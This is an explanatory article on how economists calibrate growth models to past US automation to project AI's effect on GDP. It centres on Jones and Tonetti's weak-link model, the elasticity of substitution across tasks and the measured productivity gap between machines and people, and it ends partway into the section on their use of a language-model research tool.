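# How long an AI automation wave takes to show in GDP: growth scenarios calibrated to history

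## What a calibrated growth scenario is

A calibrated growth scenario is a simulation of an economy's future. Economists set a model's numbers so that it reproduces the past, then run it forward. Some now use this method to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, the long process of machines taking over work from people, and base their estimates on the record of earlier automation.

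*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), points out that a desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors, the switches that do a chip's arithmetic, as people had in the 1970s. Yet average income in the United States has less than tripled in that time, growing roughly 2 percent a year, about as fast as it had before there were computers. On his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), the economist Timothy Taylor asks roughly whether anyone in 1970 who knew that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper would have predicted unchanged growth, and the answer is probably no.

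### The 2 percent record

Economists use GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, as a measure of average income. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015), GDP per person in the United States rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is a nearly 17-fold rise, at a pace that doubles income every 35 years.

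The pace did vary, averaging 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They eventually appeared in the statistics too, when growth rose to 2.55 percent from 1995 to 2001, during the dot-com boom. Growth then fell to 1.72 percent over the next six years.

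A straight line through this record has predicted later GDP per person very well. Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to the years since 1880 and uses it to predict GDP per person in 1987. The prediction is off by about 5 percent.

The same method would have failed badly a century earlier. In the long-run figures for Western Europe and the United States that Jones reprinted in 2015, income per person grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820. Extending that rate from 1820 would have predicted an income per person of about $1,600 in 2006, in 1990 dollars, but the actual figure was $26,200. Growth has been steady for the last 150 years, but over longer periods the growth rate has risen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that 120 years of steady growth are too little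 evidence to rule out a future increase in the rate.

### Moore's Law

Moore's Law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is 41 percent growth a year, compounded annually. Growth economists usually measure growth in natural logarithms, which treat it as continuous and give a rate of about 35 percent a year (the logarithm of 2, divided by two years). At that rate, a 100-million-fold increase takes about 53 years, which fits the span from the early 1970s to now.

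Keeping chips improving at this rate has taken a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Economists also use "Moore's Law" loosely for any fast, sustained progress in machines, often at rates far below 35 percent.

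### Two readings of the same line

*AI and Economic Growth*, a talk Jones (2025) gave at the San Francisco Fed, offers two interpretations of what the 2 percent line implies about AI. The optimistic one is that AI will raise growth. Software that can do most cognitive work can also do research, including designing better chips, robots and AI. Once it exists, firms can run billions of copies, so the supply of new ideas depends less on the number of human researchers.

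Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all changed how people live, but none moved growth away from its trend for long. The pessimistic explanation is that each may have arrived as the gains from earlier inventions were running out, so the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. AI would then be the next invention to sustain that rate.

Decent evidence supports the mechanism behind this view. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the 2020 paper's estimate that research productivity across the whole US economy halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. Growth may already be slowing. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), US labor productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6 percent a year since.

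Jones admits that spending his career on this chart biases him toward the pessimistic explanation. He still expects AI to change the economy profoundly over about 25 years, and he regards continued 2 percent growth as the worst case. The chart can't settle the question, because the growth rate would also be flat if strong forces had been offsetting each other all along. Answering it requires measuring those forces.

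### The paper and its vocabulary

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, attempt that measurement in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They ask how much of past US growth came from automation and what the answer implies for the coming decades of AI. They run two main simulations. The continuation scenario fits the model to the whole US private business sector since 1950. The Moore's-Law scenario assumes that machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they did in the computer sector. Growth accelerates in both, but slowly, because of what they call weak links. These are essential tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, so the scarcest ones limit total output.

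The paper is a working draft, and its numbers have changed. One of the most important is the productivity gap, which is how much faster per year machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put it at 5 percentage points or more in every sector they studied, and by the end of March they had cut that to 3 points or more. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, fell from 0.5 in their January slides to 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reader's account from July, gives 0.2. The projected acceleration remained slow through these revisions, but the exact figures deserve less trust than the general pattern.

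Four terms recur throughout the model.

A *task* is one of a fixed list of things that people or machines must do to produce output. Tilling the soil is a task that farmers have always had to do. Only the procedure has changed, from people with hoes to horses with plows, then tractors, then tractors that steer by GPS.

*Automation* is the switch of a task from labor to capital (machines, buildings and software). Firms switch when capital becomes the cheaper way to do the task. For example, GPS guidance automates the steering that a tractor driver used to do.

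The *capital share* is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. It averaged 35 percent in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labor do not explain. Suppose output grows by 2.9 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent. Capital accounts for 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points and labor for 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2 percent, the sector's actual average since 1950. Moses Abramovitz, an early growth economist, called this residual a measure of our ignorance. Jones and Tonetti are in effect trying to measure how much of it comes from automation.

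### How calibration works

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters, the fixed numbers in its equations, so that its output matches data. A simplified example uses figures from the March draft. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the private business sector's tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so people's share fell from 67 percent to 19 percent. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, that fraction must be about 1.7 percent to match this fall over 73 years.

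This simple rule also fits estimates well for years that weren't used to choose the fraction. It implies that machines did 56 percent of tasks in 1975 and 72 percent in 2000, compared with Jones and Tonetti's estimates of 55 and 72 percent. It projects that people will do about 12 percent of tasks in 2050.

The full model is richer. Research improves machines, better machines speed up automation, and the fraction therefore rises over time instead of staying at 1.7 percent. It also has many more parameters, and they rest on very different kinds of support:

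| Quantity | Value in the March 2026 draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 | 35, 33, 33 and 42 percent | Official US data |
| Automated share of tasks in the same years | 33, 55, 72 and 81 percent | Estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks | 0.3 | Judgment, guided by published estimates |
| Yearly improvement of people at their tasks | 0.5 percent | Jones and Tonetti's own assumption |
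| Whether people keep some tasks forever | Three alternatives | Chosen to illustrate different endings |

Only the capital share here comes from official statistics. The record up to 2023 contains almost no evidence on whether machines will ever take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and run all three alternatives.

The Moore's-Law scenario mainly changes the productivity gap. In the March draft, the gap is 3.6 percent a year for private business as a whole and 9.5 percent for the computer sector, and the scenario applies the higher figure everywhere. The name, which uses "Moore's Law" loosely, comes from slides for a May 2026 talk in which Jones describes a future where "Moore's Law applies everywhere". A lead that grows by 9.5 percent a year takes about seven years to double, while transistor counts double in two. The 9.5 percent also describes the machines that manufacture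 computers and electronics, relative to the people who work in that industry, rather than transistor counts.

### Scenarios, forecasts and trend lines

A scenario is a conditional statement. If machines everywhere gain on people at 9.5 percent a year, and the rest of the model holds, then income follows a certain path. The scenario doesn't include the probability that these conditions hold. Jones and Tonetti consider their two simulations extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them, but they assign no probabilities.

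A probabilistic forecast would have to say how likely an outcome is, for example by giving growth above 5 percent in 2040 a one-in-five chance. People often confuse such forecasts with scenarios, which work out what follows from an assumption. Cunningham (2025) lists published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, among them 0.07 percent from one 2024 paper and 18 percent from another. The 18 percent figure was worked out on the assumption of artificial general intelligence, so much of the gap between the two numbers comes from different assumptions. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and contrasts this with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. The 30 percent is a personal expectation, while the 13 percent follows from an assumption. The dispute is over that assumption, because the blogger expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030.

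Extrapolating a trend line requires no theory of what produced the growth. Jones and Tonetti use such a line as their baseline and measure the gain from AI as the gap between simulated income and income at constant growth. This may understate AI's contribution. Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023) summarises Jones's reasons to expect slower growth in future, chiefly that slower population growth leaves fewer people to find new ideas and that education levels have largely stopped rising. If growth without AI would have fallen below 2 percent, AI would account for some of the growth even in an economy that stayed exactly on the trend line.

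### What a fit to the past leaves open

Calibrating to past automation has the advantage of replacing guesses about magnitudes with measurements. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in an earlier paper on AI and growth that if AI is the next phase of a process that began with steam and electricity, historical experience can inform estimates of its effects. The argument depends on whether AI does continue that process.

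Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts calibration as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it should persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Fitting a model to several decades of data gives the parameter values for those decades, and AI could change them. For instance, AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would make research more productive than the calibration allows. Coey also objects to the model's structure, in which new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. Real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that were holding output back.

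These seem like fair objections, and the Moore's-Law scenario addresses them only partly. It allows for much faster machine progress, at a rate that at least one industry has sustained. But it keeps the continuation scenario's low elasticity of substitution across tasks and its assumptions about how research turns effort into ideas.

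## Weak links and the limits of partial automation

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, well below one, so weak links hold back growth in their scenarios. How much weak links limit output depends heavily on the exact value of σ, which economists know only roughly.

### How tasks combine

Jones and Tonetti combine tasks using what economists call a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Its simplest form is

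$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y is total output and Y_i is the amount of task i that people or machines complete. The full version adds a weight for each task's importance and a multiplier for productivity gains that aren't tied to particular tasks.

σ describes how firms respond to prices. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 3 percent more of it relative to the other, so the cheaper task's share of their spending falls. If σ were above one, they would use so much more of the cheaper task that its share would rise.

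Take a delivery company with two tasks, sorting parcels and carrying them to the door. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. The company starts with 100 units of each task, which gives an output of 50, and then buys sorting machines:

| Sorting | Carrying | Output | Carrying's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 percent |
| 200 | 100 | 67 | 67 percent |
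| 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 91 percent |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |

Ten times as much sorting raises output by 82 percent, and unlimited sorting only doubles it. Doubling both tasks would have the same effect as unlimited sorting. Without more carrying, output cannot exceed 100, so carrying is the weak link. If σ were 2, ten times as much sorting would more than quadruple output, and output could grow without limit as sorting increased.

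The work that stays scarce also becomes more valuable. Carrying's income quadruples, from half of an output of 50 to all of an output of 100. Benjamin Jones, an economist who has worked with Charles Jones on AI and growth, concludes in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that as long as AI doesn't replace all human labor, workers as a group are better off if AI is vastly better than people at the jobs it takes over than if it is only slightly better.

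Within a single task, by contrast, capital and labor are perfect substitutes in the model. A machine that sorts as many parcels as five people do can replace all five. Machines can therefore take over a whole task, such as sorting, but sorting more parcels does not make up for failing to deliver them.

### From O-rings to AI

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studied production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. O-rings are the rubber seals that failed in the cold and led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product requires ten tasks and workers get each one right 95 percent of the time, all ten go right only about 60 percent of the time. If workers get each task right 99 percent of the time, the figure is about 90 percent.

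Small differences in skill therefore produce large differences in output. A careless worker does the most damage alongside careful ones, so firms group skilled workers together. Kremer used this to help explain why wages and national incomes differ so much. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* notes that the theory also requires that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. Kremer's mathematics differs slightly from Jones and Tonetti's. He multiplies the tasks' success rates, which corresponds to a σ of one, and output is limited because no success rate can exceed 100 percent.

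In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a related problem in terms of prices. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, which pulls the whole economy's growth down toward their pace.

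*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) used weak links to explain why the richest countries are more than 50 times as rich as the poorest. Inputs bought from other firms make up about half the value of what a firm produces. If power cuts make steel more expensive, machines made of steel become more expensive too, and so do the goods those machines make. At a share of one half, these knock-on effects double the original damage (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Weak links make the damage worse, because a firm that lacks reliable electricity can't make up for it with more of something else.

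Aghion, Jones and Jones brought these ideas to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, and the tasks left to people hold back growth. They called these tasks "bottlenecks", but Jones and Tonetti find "weak links" a more fitting name in the January draft of their paper. The 2019 model held the productivity of people and machines at each task constant. Jones and Tonetti let both improve, which matters because Baumol's effect lowers machines' share of income as they get cheaper.

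Automating new tasks raises the capital share, while Baumol's effect lowers it as costs fall on tasks that machines already do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper in which machines learn from accumulated data, finds that the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect when tasks are complements, so the capital share rises. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the two effects have been close in size. Machines' estimated share of tasks more than doubled between 1950 and 2023, yet capital's share of income averaged 35 percent over those years and was only 42 percent in 2023.

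### The value of infinite productivity

The CES function gives a simple formula for how much output rises in the extreme case where AI makes some group of tasks infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changes.

Under the production function, output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ equals a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of income. If the tasks that AI will transform have a combined income share of s, the remaining tasks account for 1−s of the sum.

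When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks as the task becomes more plentiful. At infinite productivity the transformed tasks' terms reach zero, and only the fraction 1−s of the sum remains. Undoing the exponent gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to two examples. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive work they assume a share of one third, because labor earns about two thirds of GDP and they suppose that half of that pays for work AI could do. Output is multiplied by these amounts:

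| σ | Infinite software (s = 2 percent) | Infinite cognitive work (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

At their March value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, infinite software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Infinite cognitive work would raise it by 19 percent (the draft prints 18, a small rounding error). In his May slides, Jones tells a general audience that infinite software would add 2 percent, reasoning that an infinitely productive task adds its own share of GDP. For small shares, that rule holds only when σ is 0.5, and at 0.3 the gain is less than half as large.

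With σ at 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work would raise output by 14 percent, about three quarters of the gain from an infinite amount. Once AI supplies plenty of this work, further improvement in the same tasks would add very little to output.

The gains grow rapidly as σ approaches one. At 0.99, infinitely productive software would multiply output more than sevenfold, and at exactly one the gain is infinite, since no task is then essential. But gains this large require infinite productivity. At a σ of one, making software 100 million times more productive would raise output by only about 45 percent.

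Most of the potential gain from automation comes from the last links. Jones's slides describe the effect as modest when 17 of the 20 links in a chain become infinitely strong. If all 20 links have equal shares of income, s is 85 percent, and at a σ of 0.3 output rises to about 2.3 times its old level. Infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy would raise output to 3.6 times its old level, and in 99 percent to about seven times.

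The formula probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. In the example, capital, cognitive labor and other labor each earn a third of income. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the labor on those tasks would double. At a σ of 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Few office workers could become good electricians or nurses quickly, so the gain in the first decade or so would probably be somewhere in between. Jones and Tonetti's full simulations let workers change tasks and let automation produce new ideas, both of which the formula leaves out.

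### Why 50 percent became 19

Jones has published two very different estimates of how much automating cognitive work would raise GDP. In the early 2026 draft of "A.I. and Our Economic Future", he estimated that the gain might be roughly 50 percent over a decade, according to *The Compounding Fail*, a critical blog post about the draft. On Conversable Economist, Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the final version that summer, reports a gain of 19 percent.

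The formula accounts for both. Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026 use a σ of 0.5 and an income share of one third, which gives 50 percent. For the published example, an income share of one half with a σ of 0.2 gives 18.9 percent, and an income share of one third with a σ of 0.3 gives 19.0 percent, so the total alone can't show which pair Jones used. The first pair better fits Taylor's description of the example as one in which AI replaces cognitive labor that makes up half of economic inputs. Its σ of 0.2 is also the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to Jones and Tonetti's paper in July.

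Either way, the lower σ is responsible for the drop. Raising the income share from one third to one half while keeping σ at 0.5 would have increased the gain from 50 to 100 percent. Spread over ten years, a 50 percent gain adds about 4.1 percentage points to annual growth, while a 19 percent gain adds about 1.8. The draft gave 5 instead of 4.1 because it ignored compounding, as the blog post points out. In both cases the extra growth stops once output reaches its new, higher level.

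This revision is large, even though it was not based on new data about AI. Elsewhere in the model, a lower σ also reduces the measured productivity gap and makes explosive growth less likely.

### Evidence for a low elasticity

Nobody has measured σ directly, but many studies estimate a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis in which Gechert and others (2022) argue for an average of 0.3. They also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021) and of about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025).

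In their model, these numbers are upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms can do less of the tasks that use people and more of the tasks that use machines, and σ measures how easily they can make that change. They can also automate some of the tasks that people do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labor capture both responses, so they should be higher than σ.

By this logic, if the meta-analysis is right, a σ of 0.3 is slightly high and the 0.2 that appeared by July is more natural. But if the top of Oberfield and Raval's range is right, the same logic allows any value up to 0.7. Infinite cognitive work would raise output by 11 percent at a σ of 0.2 and by 158 percent at 0.7, so the upper bound is too loose to establish that the gain is small.

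The argument also assumes that every pair of tasks is equally hard to substitute. If the tasks AI can do are unusually good substitutes for the tasks people keep, for instance because better diagnosis reduces the need for nursing, estimates based on capital and labor in general would not reflect this.

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of income that goes to owners of computers. In US private business, this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers spread throughout the economy over this period, but their price fell faster than their use grew. This is consistent with a σ below one, because falling prices would have raised the share if σ were above one.

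The chart is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. With a σ of 0.3 and an unchanged set of tasks done by computers, a single halving of computing's relative price would have cut computing's share of income from 4.3 to 2.7 percent. The price of computing has fallen by far more than half since 2000, so something must have held the share up. The model's explanation is that firms gave computers many more tasks. A σ much closer to one would also explain it, and the income share alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The data come from a 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics release, which is too early to include most of the recent spending on AI chips.

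### Whether the elasticity lasts

Even a perfect estimate from past data might not hold for the next 40 years, because firms have a strong reason to redesign production around a bottleneck and consumers can buy something else.

Jones himself made a version of this argument about two decades ago, in a paper that proposes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one in the short run but equal to one in the long run. A factory built around one production method has little room to swap workers for machines. Given enough time, its owners can adopt a different method, and the full range of known methods allows much more substitution than any single one. A σ of one across tasks would remove the ceiling on output.

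That doesn't quite follow, because the paper concerns capital and labor. A long-run elasticity of one between them is compatible with a low σ if firms get most of their flexibility from automating more tasks, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. The model also allows some redesign, since a new method such as self-checkout counts as a more productive way to do an old task.

The model can't easily represent a redesign that makes a task unnecessary, or a new product that needs different tasks. Jones and Tonetti fixed the list of tasks partly because, when every task is essential, adding one can reduce output. They report that a more complicated version, in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, gives many of the same predictions.

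Consumers may be better able than firms to substitute away from weak links. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the working-paper version of Jones's 2011 article, models an economy in which inputs are hard to substitute for one another but consumer goods are easy to substitute. GDP then depends disproportionately on the most productive industries, because consumers buy more of what those industries make. If AI could produce films with no human help and audiences were happy to watch them instead of going to the theater, the shortage of actors would matter much less. This only works for goods that have no human weak link of their own, so a film that still needs a human director would face the same limit as before.

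History gives some reason to doubt that people substitute this freely between broad categories of goods. US farm productivity has grown by 3.3 percent a year since 1950, nearly three times as fast as productivity in private business as a whole. Families spent the savings on other things, including health care and education, where productivity grows slowly, rather than spending a growing share of their income on food. This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it has persisted even though firms and consumers have had decades to adapt.

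AI may also become harder to substitute for labor as it spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system for a task and then a smaller cost each time they use it. Applied to computer vision, the model projects that 23 percent of firms, employing 60 percent of workers, will adopt it by 2035. As adoption spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI falls from above one to below one, and labor's share of income falls and then recovers. If that pattern is general, data from the early years of AI adoption would make people look more replaceable than they turn out to be.

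Automation can also create work for people. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people's capacity to check what AI produces will become a bottleneck, and that most models of AI and growth ignore it by assuming that automated work turns into economic value without friction. Better AI might eventually do the checking too, but someone would first have to establish that it can be trusted with that work.

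The most serious objection to relying on the elasticity σ is that the remaining weak links may not be human. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once machines do all the work that growth requires. Weak links such as energy supply would still exist, but people's slow improvement would no longer limit growth. Bayesian Investor also doubts that growth requires professional sport, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades.

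The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck tasks from other tasks, using a definition that *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states formally. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of the task or its marginal value also grows without limit. Power generation probably qualifies, while professional sport may not. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do every bottleneck task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds the possibility that no amount of computing power can automate some essential physical task, so people keep doing it.

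A σ well below one seems a reasonable assumption for the next decade or two, since it fits how spending responded to cheap computers and cheap food. It is much less secure for 2060, because firms may have rebuilt whole industries around AI by then. If machines can take over the essential human tasks as quickly as Bayesian Investor expects, even a very low σ would not keep growth slow for long.

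## How past automation is measured

How soon machines can take over the remaining human tasks depends partly on how quickly they have been improving relative to people. Official statistics cover output, hours, capital and incomes, but they don't measure this relative improvement, such as how much faster tractors have improved at tilling soil than farmers have. Jones and Tonetti infer it by combining official data with an assumption about which tasks firms automate and a language model's estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over.

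### Three kinds of productivity

In the model, the amount of task i that a firm completes is

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki} K_i + \psi_{\ell i} L_i$$

where K_i and L_i are the capital and labor that the firm assigns to the task. The term ψ_ki is how much of the task one unit of capital completes, and ψ_ℓi is the same for one unit of labor. Both can differ from task to task and grow at different rates.

Another term, Z, multiplies the output of the whole economy or industry. It covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better quality, new kinds of goods, and the misallocation of capital and labor.

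This setup always treats a faster computer as an improvement in capital at the tasks computers do. That settles an old puzzle in growth economics about whether a faster computer amounts to more computers or to more productive workers. An accountant with a spreadsheet may earn more because arithmetic has become plentiful while the accountant's judgment is still scarce, but the spreadsheet doesn't improve that judgment.

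Under this definition, it isn't surprising that people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's college graduates would be than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and answer that the difference is probably small. Rising education doesn't change this, because official statistics count it as an increase in labor and so exclude it from TFP.

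### Why the switch itself adds nothing

A firm gives a task to whichever is cheaper, capital or labor. If a unit of capital costs r and a unit of labor costs w, the firm uses capital when

$$\frac{r}{\psi_{ki}} \le \frac{w}{\psi_{\ell i}}$$

Suppose a welder in a car plant earns $30 an hour and makes 10 welds an hour, so each weld costs $3. A robot costs $60 an hour and makes 15 welds, or $4 each, so the plant keeps the welder. Once the robot can make 20 welds an hour, it also costs $3 a weld, and the plant switches.

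The plant saves nothing on the day it switches to robots, but it saves money later because robots improve faster than welders. Suppose robots become 5 percent more productive each year and welders 0.5 percent, while wages and the hourly cost of a robot stay the same. After ten years, a weld costs $1.84 by robot and would have cost $2.85 by hand.

Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds for the whole economy as long as productivity, wages and the cost of capital change smoothly. Each task then switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. They also assume that no task goes back to people, which seems safe over periods of a decade or more.

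The share of past growth that came from automation depends on whether automation includes the improvement of machines after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. The answer is nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if firms like Apple and Google count as new only in their first year. One of their answers for automation is zero. In a February talk at Princeton, they put its contribution at around half of past growth, and other definitions in their paper give more.

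### The accounting equation

Because the switches add nothing, TFP growth is an average of how fast machines improve and how fast people improve, plus growth in everything else. The weights in the average are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. If g stands for a yearly growth rate and s_K for the capital share,

$$g_{TFP} = s_K\, g_k + (1-s_K)\, g_\ell + g_Z$$

and rearranging gives the central equation of the paper:

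$$g_{TFP} = \underbrace{(g_Z + g_\ell)}_{\text{baseline}} + s_K \underbrace{(g_k - g_\ell)}_{\text{productivity gap}}$$

The baseline is the growth that would occur if machines improved only as fast as people. The productivity gap is how much faster machines improve than people, and it raises TFP growth only in proportion to capital's share of income. In 2023, machines did an estimated 81 percent of tasks, but capital's share of income was 42 percent, so each percentage point of the gap added 0.42 points to TFP growth.

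Automation matters in this equation because it counters Baumol's effect, which would otherwise shrink the capital share. If machines took over no new tasks, the gap would add less and less to growth.

Official data supply TFP growth and the capital share, but not the baseline or the gap. Finding two unknowns requires another equation.

### Working out the gap

When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers is spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor. The effect on output is the same as if every worker had become more productive, so economists call the gain labor-augmenting. Its growth rate, g_A, is close to the growth of output per unit of labor, with a small correction for changes in labor's share of income, so it can also be calculated from official data.

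In the model, labor-augmenting growth is the baseline plus the effect of this concentration:

$$g_A = (g_Z + g_\ell) + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This version of the equation assumes that a newly automated task used as much labor as the average human task.

For the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, g_A was 2.3 percent a year and x was 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.3, 1/(1−σ) is 1.43, so concentrating labor on fewer tasks contributed 1.43 × 1.7 = 2.4 points. Subtracting this from g_A leaves a baseline of −0.1 points. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, which is 1.3 points above the baseline, so the faster improvement of machines must have contributed those 1.3 points. Dividing them by the capital share of 0.35 gives a gap between machine and human productivity growth of 3.7 percent a year,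 or 3.6 with unrounded inputs. At that rate, the productivity of machines relative to people doubles about every 19 years.

For the computer and electronics industry from 1987 to 2017, the same steps start with labor-augmenting growth of 15.0 percent and an automation rate of 4.2 percent. Concentration contributes 6.0 points, which leaves a baseline of 9.0. TFP grew 12.8 percent a year, so machines' lead contributed 3.8 points. With a capital share of 0.41, the gap is about 9.5 percent, allowing for rounding.

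| Sector | TFP growth | Automation rate | Capital share | Baseline (at most) | Productivity gap (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.35 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 0.41 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.43 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

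Growth rates are percentages per year. The figures for private business and agriculture start in 1950, and the rest cover 1987 to 2017.

The gap in retail trade is almost as large as the gap in computers, although TFP in retail grew only about one-seventh as fast. Capital earns only a fifth of retail income, so machines there would have needed a very large lead to account for even modest growth. Dividing by such a small share also magnifies any error in the other numbers.

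In the computer industry, the baseline accounts for most of the growth. It combines people's improvement at their tasks with everything else, including better quality, which the data can't separate. The Moore's-Law scenario applies the industry's 9.5 percent gap, but not its 9.0 percent baseline, to the whole economy, so even this scenario doesn't assume that every industry will grow like the computer industry.

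The baseline for private business also has an odd implication. Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, so everything else must have lowered productivity by 0.6 percent a year since 1950, despite new products and better quality. They suggest that misallocation may have worsened. An overestimate of the automation rate would produce the same result.

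### Moravec's paradox

The calculation above assumes that newly automated tasks had used as much labor as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti need to assume only that these tasks used at least that much. If they used more, automation freed more labor than the calculation assumes, so the true baseline is lower and the true gap is larger. The table therefore gives the baseline as an upper bound and the gap as a lower bound.

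They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Human walking, dexterity and vision improved over millions of years of evolution, so they are hard for machines to match. Human ability at chess and complex mathematics did not evolve to a comparable degree.

The paradox is connected to labor costs through weak links, the essential tasks that people are bad at. Firms can't simply do less of these tasks, so they assign more workers to them. If machines also tend to be good at these tasks, firms will automate the ones with high labor costs first. Threshing grain fits this pattern, since one combine harvester now does work that once took dozens of people.

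But the paradox describes a tendency, and it compares how well people and machines do different tasks, not how much labor each task uses. A task can use a lot of labor because it is important. Jones and Tonetti argue that differences in importance would weaken the pattern but not reverse it, as long as important tasks aren't systematically the ones people are good at. They add that future research could test the assumption by measuring how much labor firms used for tasks just before automating them.

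### Asking a language model what machines did

There is no official source for the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to go through the historical literature on each industry, but decided that keeping many people's judgments consistent would be too large a project. Instead, they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

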